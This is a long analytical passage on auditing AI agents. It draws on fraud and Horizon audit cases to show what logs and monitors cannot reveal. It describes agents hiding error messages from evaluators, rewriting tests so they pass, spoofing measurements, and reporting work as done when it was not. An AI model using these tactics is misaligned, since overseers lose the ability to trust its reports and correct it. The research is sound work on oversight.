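The auditor then writes to the hotel, whose reply will be stronger evidence than the whole file. Suppose the hotel would confirm 95% of its real purchases and, through carelessness, 5% of purchases it never made. The chance that the sale is false drops to about 0.6% if the hotel confirms the purchase and rises to about 68% if it denies it.

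Examining more of a company's own papers can sometimes expose a fraud, because forgers make mistakes. The SEC thought that McKesson's records contained enough oddities to alert an inquisitive auditor. But if the forger is careful, another fifty invoices give the auditor almost no further evidence.

The numbers also change if the hotel's manager is the bookkeeper's brother, because he would confirm the false sale every time. His letter would then be no better evidence than the invoice. The main objection to relying on outside sources is that a fraudster can forge their documents or recruit them.

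Parmalat is weak evidence for the objection, because Bank of America had not vouched for the account. The forged letter was a company document with the bank's logo on it, and the truth came out once a regulator made the auditors ask the bank. A direct channel between auditor and bank is a good remedy for this kind of forgery, provided that the auditor is honest. Ferrarini and Giudici report an allegation that two of Bonlat's auditors knew about the fraud and had suggested creating Bonlat so that Deloitte would not discover it. If the allegation is true, better rules for sending letters would have achieved little.

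Wirecard is a more serious problem because, if the trustee knowingly passed on forgeries, a secure channel to the trustee would have delivered them intact. It would also have delivered the letters from McKesson's suppliers intact. Under AS 2310, auditors are supposed to consider what they know about a source's motives, but they may have no way to learn of a secret arrangement.

The Philippine banks readily contradicted the documents. They had no apparent stake in the fraud, and they could look up whether Wirecard was a customer. A bank's own ledger is better evidence of a balance than a trustee's letter about it, and evidence is also better when the company didn't choose the source. Checking more sources doesn't rule out collusion, but it makes collusion harder because the fraudster has to recruit more people, any of whom may refuse or talk.

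### Horizon

At the British Post Office, the records showed losses that had not occurred. The Post Office and the courts believed the records over people who were telling the truth. Of the four cases, this one is the closest to an agent's log, because software produced the false figures without anyone forging them.

In 1999, the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their sales and payments. Horizon then calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office generally treated the difference as a real loss and demanded the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data.

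In 2015, an error at Dalmellington in Scotland created a false shortfall in a branch's accounts. A subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash from a main branch to a smaller outreach service and recorded its arrival. The screen failed to clear, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same cash again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. All four entries came from real key presses, but only one matched a delivery of cash. Checking them against the sending branch's record of a single £8,000 pouch would have revealed the error.

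Physical inspection didn't protect against false records. The Post Office sent its own auditors to count the cash in branches, but they could count accurately and still compare the result with a wrong ledger figure. A mismatch doesn't show whether the count or the ledger is wrong, and the Post Office usually assumed that the person responsible for the cash was at fault.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a £2,000 shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office eventually accused her of stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid the theft charge. Horizon's false figures had led her, like many others, to sign off accounts she knew did not match her cash so that she could keep the branch open.

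The law made the figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed the computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Fujitsu held much of that evidence, and subpostmasters couldn't search it themselves. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

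Before that, in April 2021, the Court of Appeal had considered 42 appeals. It asked whether Horizon's reliability had been essential to each prosecution, and whether independent evidence showed that money was actually missing, rather than just recorded as missing in Horizon. It quashed 39 of the convictions, including Hamilton's, and upheld the other three because it found that those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

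## Why identical logs can come from harmless and harmful actions

Horizon's accounts for the Dalmellington branch contained four deliveries of £8,000. If four pouches had arrived and somebody had stolen three, the accounts would have contained the same four entries. An investigator who had only the accounts could not have told a theft from a stuck screen that recorded one delivery four times.

A harmless situation and a harmful one can produce identical logs. A monitor that sees only an AI agent's logs can't tell the two apart, so it has to give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

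When a harmless action and a harmful one produce the same log, even a more sophisticated monitor can't tell them apart from the log alone. Flagging the log at random doesn't help either. If a monitor flags it 30% of the time, it raises a false alarm in 30% of the harmless cases and misses 70% of the harmful ones. The two error rates add up to 100% at any flagging rate.

Harmless and harmful actions can easily produce identical logs. An email giving the timber merchant's new account number could come from the merchant, who has changed banks, or from a thief with access to the merchant's mailbox, and the agent's log of the payment would be the same either way. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which deals with agents that act on physical objects, builds test cases by taking an instruction that is safe in most places and putting it in a place where it isn't. In one, the agent has to turn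 on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The agent can't conclude that this is unsafe from the instruction and general knowledge alone, but it can if it also sees the desk. A log that recorded the command but no image would be the same whether or not the workshop caught fire.

How often must a monitor be wrong? For each possible log, the best it can do is assume whichever case is likelier, harm or no harm. It then errs whenever the other case is true. Adding up those errors gives the lowest error rate that any monitor can reach from the logs alone:

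minimum error = Σ over logs ℓ of min[ P(ℓ, harm), P(ℓ, no harm) ]

Here P(ℓ, harm) is the probability that a run produces log ℓ and also does harm. Statisticians call the total the Bayes error. Suppose the furniture maker's agent pays 1,000 invoices, and its logs come in three kinds:

| What the log shows | Proper payments | Payments to thieves | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details match the ledger | 899 | 1 | 1 |
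| Details changed, with an email explaining why | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Details changed, with no explanation | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The best policy is to block only the unexplained changes. It makes 13 errors, or 1.3%, and reading these logs more skillfully cannot lower that rate. The minimum error rate is zero only if harmless and harmful actions never produce the same log.

### A thousand identical runs

Errors are rarely equally bad, but the formula treats them as if they were. Suppose a company uses an agent to practise breaking into computers on an isolated test network. Occasionally a faulty setting connects the agent to the live internet, as happened in several cybersecurity tests in 2026. Of 1,000 runs with the same log, 990 took place on the test network and 10 on the internet. Suppose also that letting a live attack through is 100 times as bad as stopping a legitimate test.

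Allowing every run leads to a loss of 1,000, because ten attacks get through, while blocking every run leads to a loss of 990. Blocking some runs at random gives a loss in between. The policy with the lowest loss, using only the log, is therefore to block every run, but then the company gets no benefit from the agent.

An outside check, such as a reading from the company's router, could show whether traffic left the building. If the check is right 99% of the time, it misses an average of 0.1 of the ten live runs, for a loss of 10, and wrongly stops an average of 9.9 of the 990 test runs, for a loss of 9.9. The total expected loss is 19.9.

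Following the check produces ten errors (0.1 plus 9.9), the same number as allowing everything, but most of them are less serious. This reduces the total loss by about 970 over the thousand runs, so the check is worth having as long as running it adds less than about 0.97 per run.

For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a check's value. Suppose the agent can make the router report "test network" whenever it is really on the internet. The check is still right about 98% of the time, since nearly all the runs are tests, but it lets through all ten attacks and wrongly stops 9.9 tests. The total loss is 1,009.9, which is worse than having no check.

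### Recording more

Keeping a better log is often the right solution, because the argument applies only to a particular record. One extra field for the network connection would separate the ten runs from the other 990.

*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the network traffic and operating-system requests of every program the agent starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, the system found that the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18%, read the files used for grading in 7%, and reached its results without the guidance supplied for the task in 17%. A monitor who knew only that the tests had passed could not have distinguished these runs from the others.

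Recording more on the agent's computer, though, can only distinguish situations that differ on that computer. Nothing on it shows who opened the bank account, for example. Even a complete record of a run may not show whether the agent broke a rule, because some rules depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before it breaks one. Every such rule must be a safety property, which means any violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps and nothing later can undo it. "Send no messages after reading a file" and "nobody waits more than an hour" are both safety properties. "Nobody waits forever" is not, because however long somebody has waited, their turn may still come.

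Rules about leaking information fail for a different reason. Suppose an agent reads a board's confidential decision about a takeover and then emails an outsider, "Let's talk on Tuesday." If the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the board decided the other way, the email reveals the decision to anyone who knows the code. If it would have written "Tuesday" regardless, the email reveals nothing about the decision. The log is the same in both cases because it doesn't record what the agent would have written if the board had decided differently.

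In practice, people enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside email at all after the agent has opened the board's papers. That prevents the leak but also blocks harmless emails. A monitor also can't enforce every safety property, because some are undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every case. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds that a monitor can detect some events but not prevent them. For example, it can block a payment but can't stop a deadline from passing.

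Schneider's limits apply to monitors that use only the steps of the run they are monitoring. An operator can get more information by running the agent again with the opposite decision in the board's papers and comparing the two emails.

### Base rates and advance testing

If 99% of runs with a given log are harmless, allowing them all is often sensible. But the minimum error already assumes a monitor that knows the proportions exactly and makes the best use of them. Given 1,000 such runs, the monitor can use the proportions to choose one verdict for all of them, but not to identify the ten that are live.

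A small change in the proportion of live runs can also change the best verdict. With the costs above, blocking becomes the better policy once more than one run in 101 is live. If 9 runs in 1,000 are live, allowing them all costs 900 and blocking them all costs 991. If 11 are live, allowing them all costs 1,100 and blocking them all costs 989. To find out which case applies, someone has to check a large sample of runs against evidence from outside the log.

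In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a case they call unrealistic, in which an overseer knows exactly how an agent behaves and how its surroundings work. This overseer could judge the agent's average performance correctly without observing anything, but would still not know how a particular run had gone.

Testing the agent beforehand is useful because testers can set up the hidden facts themselves and see what the agent does. They can learn whether it asks for confirmation when bank details change. But a good record in tests doesn't establish the facts of a later case. An agent that attacks whatever network it finds may pass every test because every network in the tests is a replica.

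Agents with different aims can also produce the same test results. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer supplies the training answers, all of them right. The agent may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both kinds of agent give the same answers until they meet a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. A test could tell them apart only if its designers knew about bugs that the engineer would miss.

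### Asking the agent

Sometimes the agent has the missing information. It may have seen signs that a network was real, or opened an old invoice with different bank details. The monitor can easily ask the agent what it knows, but getting an answer that the monitor has reason to believe is difficult. Training an agent to answer honestly requires someone who can tell which answers are honest.

In 2016, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote about a version of this called the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it in terms of two agents. A weaker agent, A, produces work, and a stronger agent, B, scores it. A tries to get a high score, so B wants the best work to score highest. This works if the score is an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A can't use anything it knows to predict B's errors.

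An overseer may not know everything an AI agent knows about its own work, even if the overseer is more intelligent. For example, a professor may be a far better historian than a student and still not know that the student copied an essay from an obscure book. The student can therefore predict that the essay will get a higher mark than it deserves. One suggestion, described in LessWrong's *informed oversight*, is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its work. The overseer then has all of the agent's information, but it also has to understand how the agent thinks, which is itself a research problem when the agent is a large AI model.

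*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a story about an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond, sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI looks for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly. Some of these actions keep thieves out. Others are too complicated for people to follow and might end with a fake in place of the diamond, or with a camera that somebody has tampered with, but the footage would look the same as if the diamond were safe.

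Christiano and colleagues think it is wise to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on the sensors because a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. They also think something has already gone wrong if the owner needs more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Researchers want to learn what happened from the predictor, a model that predicts what a camera will show. If it correctly predicts the footage after somebody tampers with the camera, its calculations must in some sense represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts. The simplest plan is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Researchers train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope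 that it still answers truthfully in hard ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into words, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. Their answers match in the easy cases. When a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. If people get even a few of the training answers wrong, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

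In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. The theorems that Friedl and colleagues published in 2026 help explain why it is hard. They apply to fully capable agents, which find the best policy for their goal however their surroundings change. If the evaluator's training answers contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the agent may still simulate the evaluator, as long as the training method doesn't favour one capable agent over another.

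The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also leaves open methods that examine a model's internal workings rather than only its behaviour. However, the proofs assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Real systems may use different ones, which could make the problem harder.

Researchers have tried several ways to resolve this ambiguity. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, looks for a way to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays put from predictions in which it only appears to. Researchers hope that the cameras show the diamond in place for a different reason in each case, and that this difference can be detected inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under several levels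 of oversight quality and then, in use, asking it for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. No ideal evaluator is available to supply examples, so the method depends on how the model extrapolates, and the model might learn to be honest or might learn to simulate a slightly more observant human.

### Training on what the monitor sees

In the 1,000-run example, the ten live runs were accidents, and the monitor did not affect their number, but training can. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training makes the preferred kind more frequent. If people see only part of what happened, training favours the behaviour that looks best in the part they see.

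Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software while a human evaluator sees a log of the output. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log, just as if the agent had never attempted it.

Suppose the evaluator scores a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −8 and no attempt at 0. An empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. If the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, it scores the empty log at −2 on average. That is better than −4, so training teaches the agent to hide errors, even though the evaluator considers a hidden failure twice as bad as a visible one. If the evaluator's suspicion rises above 50%, the empty log scores worse than a visible failure and the incentive disappears. In a small simulation with a synthetic evaluator,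 Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where their theory predicted.

Making the evaluator more suspicious solves only part of the problem, because it can cause a different failure. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to prove that it did the work by producing a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

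Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing an agent with the best possible agent. Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value the evaluator would assign from what they can see. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the best possible agent's and it also looks better to the evaluator on average. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the best possible agent's but its true performance is worse.

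They assume that a given state of the world always produces the same observation. They prove that if an agent looks best without being best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best, then the first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

This weakens the case for relying on base rates. Before training, an empty log may nearly always mean that the agent didn't try, but afterwards it may nearly always mean a hidden failure. An evaluator who still puts the chance of a hidden failure at 25% is then using an outdated estimate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

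A developer who knows what the evaluator saw and believed can account for this when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where ordinary training had gone wrong. It produced the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those results to luck. It failed in the fourth because the feedback didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the developer can learn only an average value for the two kinds of installation from the evaluator's choices. The developer could wrongly infer that people love installations with error messages switched off, and more feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

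Later work has looked for practical versions of this correction. A reward model is a program trained to predict people's ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes showing it only what the human saw, when it can't infer more from those observations than the human can. A reward model that sees the whole run can learn to associate a high rating with an error the human didn't know about.

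*RLHS* (2025) argues that training on human feedback goes wrong wherever the people giving it are seriously uncertain, including about the future, and not only when they can't see part of what happened. Someone who watches every step of a payment may still rate it too highly if the bank will later return the money.

Hiding errors isn't inevitable, however. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a setting where an AI and a person work towards the same goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. In one example, the AI's best move is to turn error logging back on so that the person can make better decisions. RLHF, by contrast, can teach an agent to hide errors because the agent's reward depends on the person's opinion of the run, and an error message lowers that opinion.

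### Measurement tampering

Developers can replace the human evaluator with several automatic measurements, but an agent can learn to make those look good too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls it "measurement tampering" when an AI subverts several measurements at once so that a bad result looks good. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests until they pass instead of fixing the program.

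Four collections of examples test whether a model can learn to detect this. One turns the diamond story into short computer programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and three measurements check whether the vault's contents are shiny enough, whether they are hard enough, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one program, a rock of the same hardness has replaced the diamond, and somebody has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. All three measurements are positive, just as they would be with the diamond in place.

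The other collections are stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive its auditors, an artificial puzzle about edited texts, and short functions with tests. One function is meant to add two numbers but just doubles the first. It passes both its tests because they are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

In each collection, the model trains on some simple examples with measurements known to be accurate and many harder ones with measurements that may be wrong. The training data doesn't identify which of the harder examples involve tampering. Roger and colleagues then measure how often the model scores a real success higher than a fake one.

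One of their methods trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise failed tampering, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that succeeded. If two measurements are positive and the third is negative, somebody may have tried to fool all three and failed. The method did best on the profit stories, though it was far from perfect, and it beat the simple methods on the edited texts. Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond programs, but none did on the functions. Roger and colleagues point out that neither the functions nor the edited texts contain failed attempts that leave strong evidence.

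These experiments used small models, and people or GPT-4 had written the tampering into the examples. Roger and colleagues did not train an AI to evade the detectors, and they list that as future work. An agent trained this way would have a reason to avoid tampering attempts that only partly succeed, which their method learns from.

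## What agents leave out of their own reports

An agent can give its user a wrong impression without tampering with anything, because the user may never open the log. A developer who gives a coding agent an hour's work often relies on the agent's own report to decide whether to accept the work.

An agent's report can be false, or true but incomplete. The agent might claim to have checked a purchase order it never opened, or report a payment without mentioning that the bank details had changed. A reader can find false claims by checking the report's sentences against the log, but to find omissions they have to start from the log and decide which entries the user needed to know about.

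### Four claims about 59 actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's log its own report covers. They studied 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection in which developers agreed to share recordings of work on their own projects. A language model split each report into separate claims, such as "I updated the config file". Simple rules matched a claim to a tool call if the claim named a file or command, and the model tried to match most of the remaining claims.

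omission = 1 − (tool calls that some claim refers to ÷ all tool calls)

On average, the reports omitted 90.6% of the actions. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one call, so the measure undercounts what summaries cover. For example, "I updated all the tests" counts as one action even if the work took twenty.

To measure recoverability, a model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. The F1 score combines the share of listed actions that happened with the share of real actions that the model listed. It averaged 0.202, hence the claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log. But four accurate claims about a 59-call session would score only about 0.13, so the figure largely reflects how short the reports are.

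An incomplete report was only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. Reports omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where this happened than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They call this repair:

repair = share of the report's steps that fit the plan, in order − share that fit the log, in order

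Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Repair is the share of reported steps that match the plan minus the share that match the log. Both reported steps match the plan and one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, median repair was zero, but it tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55).

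Part of that rise comes from how repair is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so repair can't be above zero. The comparison also uses only the type of each step, and a report with four claims can get only a few possible scores. The result suggests that reports drift towards abandoned plans, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation makes it look, and it doesn't show that any agent meant to mislead.

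### Counting false reports

The study doesn't establish how many reports are false, because its method for judging claims failed a validation check. The model that matched claims to tool calls also labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of these claims without seeing the model's labels. The model had labeled 66 as supported, and the researchers labeled 36. The two sets of labels matched on 55 claims, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

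The model accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and rejected seven that the hand coding accepted. It rated 35.3% of claims in the full data as unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude only that the true share is probably higher. The hand-coded share isn't a usable estimate either, because they picked the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all reports. The omission figure still holds, since a lenient model can only make reports look more complete than they are.

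One rejected claim was that all tests had passed, in a session where the agent had only searched the test files for text. Another was that the agent had created a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but the log contained no command that would create one.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from the same collection. One author checked each report against the earlier part of its transcript, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). Some of these claims may have been true, because "unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the evidence. Yang and colleagues don't present the figure as an estimate for the whole collection, partly because they took one report per session and could not settle every claim.

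The researchers also studied claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user challenged them. About 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often made real progress. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. This sample misses the false reports that developers believed, because those developers would not have objected.

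Better tools can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues' detector, built on the 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the transcript. It caught 87% of the claims that their annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged were ones the annotators had marked. The annotators and the detector may make some of the same mistakes, but the results suggest that a monitor with access to the transcript can find most false claims of this kind. The detector checks the claims in a report, so it isn't designed to find what the report omits.

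### When an omission misleads

An omission can mislead as badly as a false statement if the user has asked for something and will assume it happened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files and to explain how they had scoped the review. An agent got credit for a file if it had seen a single line unique to that file. Even so, it missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The files also contained planted defects, which allowed a comparison of what each kind of report concealed:

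| What the report said about an incomplete review | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Agents that had looked at every file missed 32.4% of the defects. The agents that admitted a gap did worst at finding defects, but their users knew to look further. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, with large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore won't apply to ordinary tasks.

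Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. These numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because an agent has less to gain from inventing a failure.

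Agents also leave out more when they have behaved badly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined agents whose instructions conflicted with the tests they had to pass. About 83% of the agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict in their final report, compared with about 51% of those that cheated.

Omissions complicate any attempt to train agents to report honestly. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims encourages it to leave things out. One of their agents reported adding a help label in seven places when it had added it in only six. Deleting that sentence would remove the error, but the user would no longer learn about the six labels it did add.

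### A risk the agent found

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures omission by what a reader could learn from a report rather than by how many actions it mentions. In one case, an agent was changing how Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, checks that a visitor is still logged in. The agent worked out that the new code could call a method that some websites' own user classes lack. On those sites, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error (HTTP 500) instead of an ordinary logout.

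The agent's reports did not explain why the risk was wider than the agent had first thought. When Xu and colleagues asked a model for the reason, it failed in all three attempts with only the reports and was right every time with the full record. Nobody is known to have made a bad decision because of the omission, but a supervisor deciding whether to release the change would probably want to know the reason.

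The full study covered 37 programming tasks. In each, the user told the agent to investigate a bug, fix it, test the fix and then assess any remaining risk. After each of the four stages, a model picked out facts from the record and wrote questions about them, 4,799 of which made it into the results. A model then answered the same questions from different amounts of material, with half marks for partial answers:

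| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 6,600 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,500 | 73.6% |
| The full context without stated reasoning | 107,400 | 89.0% |
| The full context | 167,400 | 92.7% |

A copy of the agent that had done the work scored 93.6% when asked directly. Scores were lower with the terminal than with the full context, partly because the terminal collapses or cuts off long outputs.

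The same model wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, which could have favoured details that are easy for models to extract. Xu and colleagues repeated the whole measurement with a different model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and found a gap of 39.8 points between the reports and the full context, close to the original 40.7. The tasks were not a random sample and tended to be easier. On a larger set of 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points.

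### Why a summary can't include everything

One objection is that the 9.4% figure is a poor measure of how good reports are, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report covering every action would be as long as the log, and users don't need to be told each time an agent lists the contents of a folder.

The objection is right about counts of actions, but reports also omit facts that a supervisor would use. Xu and colleagues had two models classify 200 questions, without access to readers' scores, by whether each concerned something useful for deciding what to do next, checking progress or assessing risk. On the questions that both models marked as relevant, readers scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full context. This gap of 36.1 points is not much smaller than the overall one. No human checked the models' classifications,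 so they are only a rough guide to what supervisors need.

The gap also persisted when the user had asked for the relevant information. In the final stage, the user told the agent to assess remaining risk. Hidden tests confirmed that 30 of the 37 fixes worked, and at the end of those 30 tasks the gap was still 34.8 points.

Many of the missing facts were partly reported. Two people examined 195 facts that readers had trouble recovering from the reports. They attributed 55% and 59% of the gap, respectively, to facts that the report mentioned without enough detail, and 42% and 34% to facts that it didn't mention. In one Django session, the agent wrote two test scripts with different purposes. Its report mentioned a test with a fake database program, which would be enough for a measure that counts mentions, but a reader couldn't tell that there were two scripts or what each one did.

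Adding another brief mention of such facts made no detectable difference to readers' scores, but adding evidence from the record raised them by about 19 points compared with the brief mention. This gain is larger than a better report would achieve, because the experimenters used the reference answers to select the evidence, and some of it closely matched the answers' wording.

The agents' reports could have been noticeably more informative without being any longer. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite them at about the same length, using the full context. On the 129 stages they could compare, a reader's score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model which kinds of fact to prioritise made no detectable difference. A reader of the rewritten reports still lost about a quarter of the marks, so a report of that length probably can't include everything.

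### Knowing what to ask

The agent can answer 93.6% of the questions, but a model that had read the record wrote them, so this result doesn't show that a supervisor needs only a short report and the chance to ask for more. Nobody can ask why the HTTP 500 risk was wider than it first seemed without knowing about the risk. A supervisor who has read only the report is more likely to ask whether there is anything else they should know.

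General requests like that seem to help much less. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues tested facts that readers couldn't infer from the existing reports. Adding an ordinary progress summary raised the score on these facts from 1.7% to 3.1%. A summary with a fixed structure raised it to 28.1%, and one that focused on failures, findings, progress and the state of the system raised it to 60.2%. The last summary was more than three times as long as the ordinary one, so some of its advantage came from length.

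Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, found a similar contrast using artificial logs. In each log, an agent makes a narrow database query and then a broader one that never returns. The user asks a question that only the broader query could answer. When Rocchia asked the model GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs. Rocchia then had it answer the user's question for 100 of the logs and attach a form with a section for anything unresolved. In about 70 of the forms, the model wrote that nothing was unresolved.

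Adding "Be honest in your response" to the user's question changed the answers more than the form did. Without it, 73 of the 100 answers didn't mention the missing data. With it, nine didn't, but 83 answers mentioned the problem and still gave the user a result based on the old, narrower query. Another model graded the answers, and Rocchia tested one model in one kind of situation, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference between the direct question and the form.

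Some specific questions require no knowledge of the case. "Did every query return a result?" makes sense after any task, and a program can often answer it from the log. The furniture maker could have its agent state with every payment whether the bank details match those used last time. A standing list of questions would catch many familiar problems, but it can only include questions somebody has thought of. It would probably have missed the Django risk, because that risk arose from the change the agent was making.

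## What a log must contain and what tamper evidence proves

A program can answer a standing question from the log only if the log has a field for the answer. Nian and colleagues propose five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict on what an agent did, with measures for each.

### An email sent at the second attempt

The paper's example is an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. In the furniture maker's version, a sales manager asks the agent to tell a delivery firm about next week's orders. The agent looks up the customers and tries to send an email that includes their phone numbers, but an automatic policy check blocks it. The agent spends six steps rewriting the draft, the manager approves the new version, and the agent sends it. The next day a customer complains that the delivery firm has her private number.

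Suppose the log has only two entries, one for the lookup and one for the email. Each gives the time, the tool and the agent, but not the person who set the task. The lookup entry omits the query and the data it returned. The email entry includes the recipient but omits the text. The company has three rules: a manager must approve every outside email, customers' phone numbers must not leave the company, and the agent may write only to firms on an approved list.

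| Condition | The auditor's question | Measures | The two-entry log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the log; average share of necessary details kept for each logged action | 2 of 4 actions; 50% of details |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to it? | Share of phases in the log; amount of activity in the missing phases | 2 of 5 phases; 8 steps missing |
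| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Share of rules the log can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it | 1 of 3 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind it? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | 0 of 4 actions; 1 link out of 3 |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the record? | Level of protection, from none to signed; time needed to verify it | None |

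The four relevant actions are the lookup, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. The rewriting is a phase of its own.

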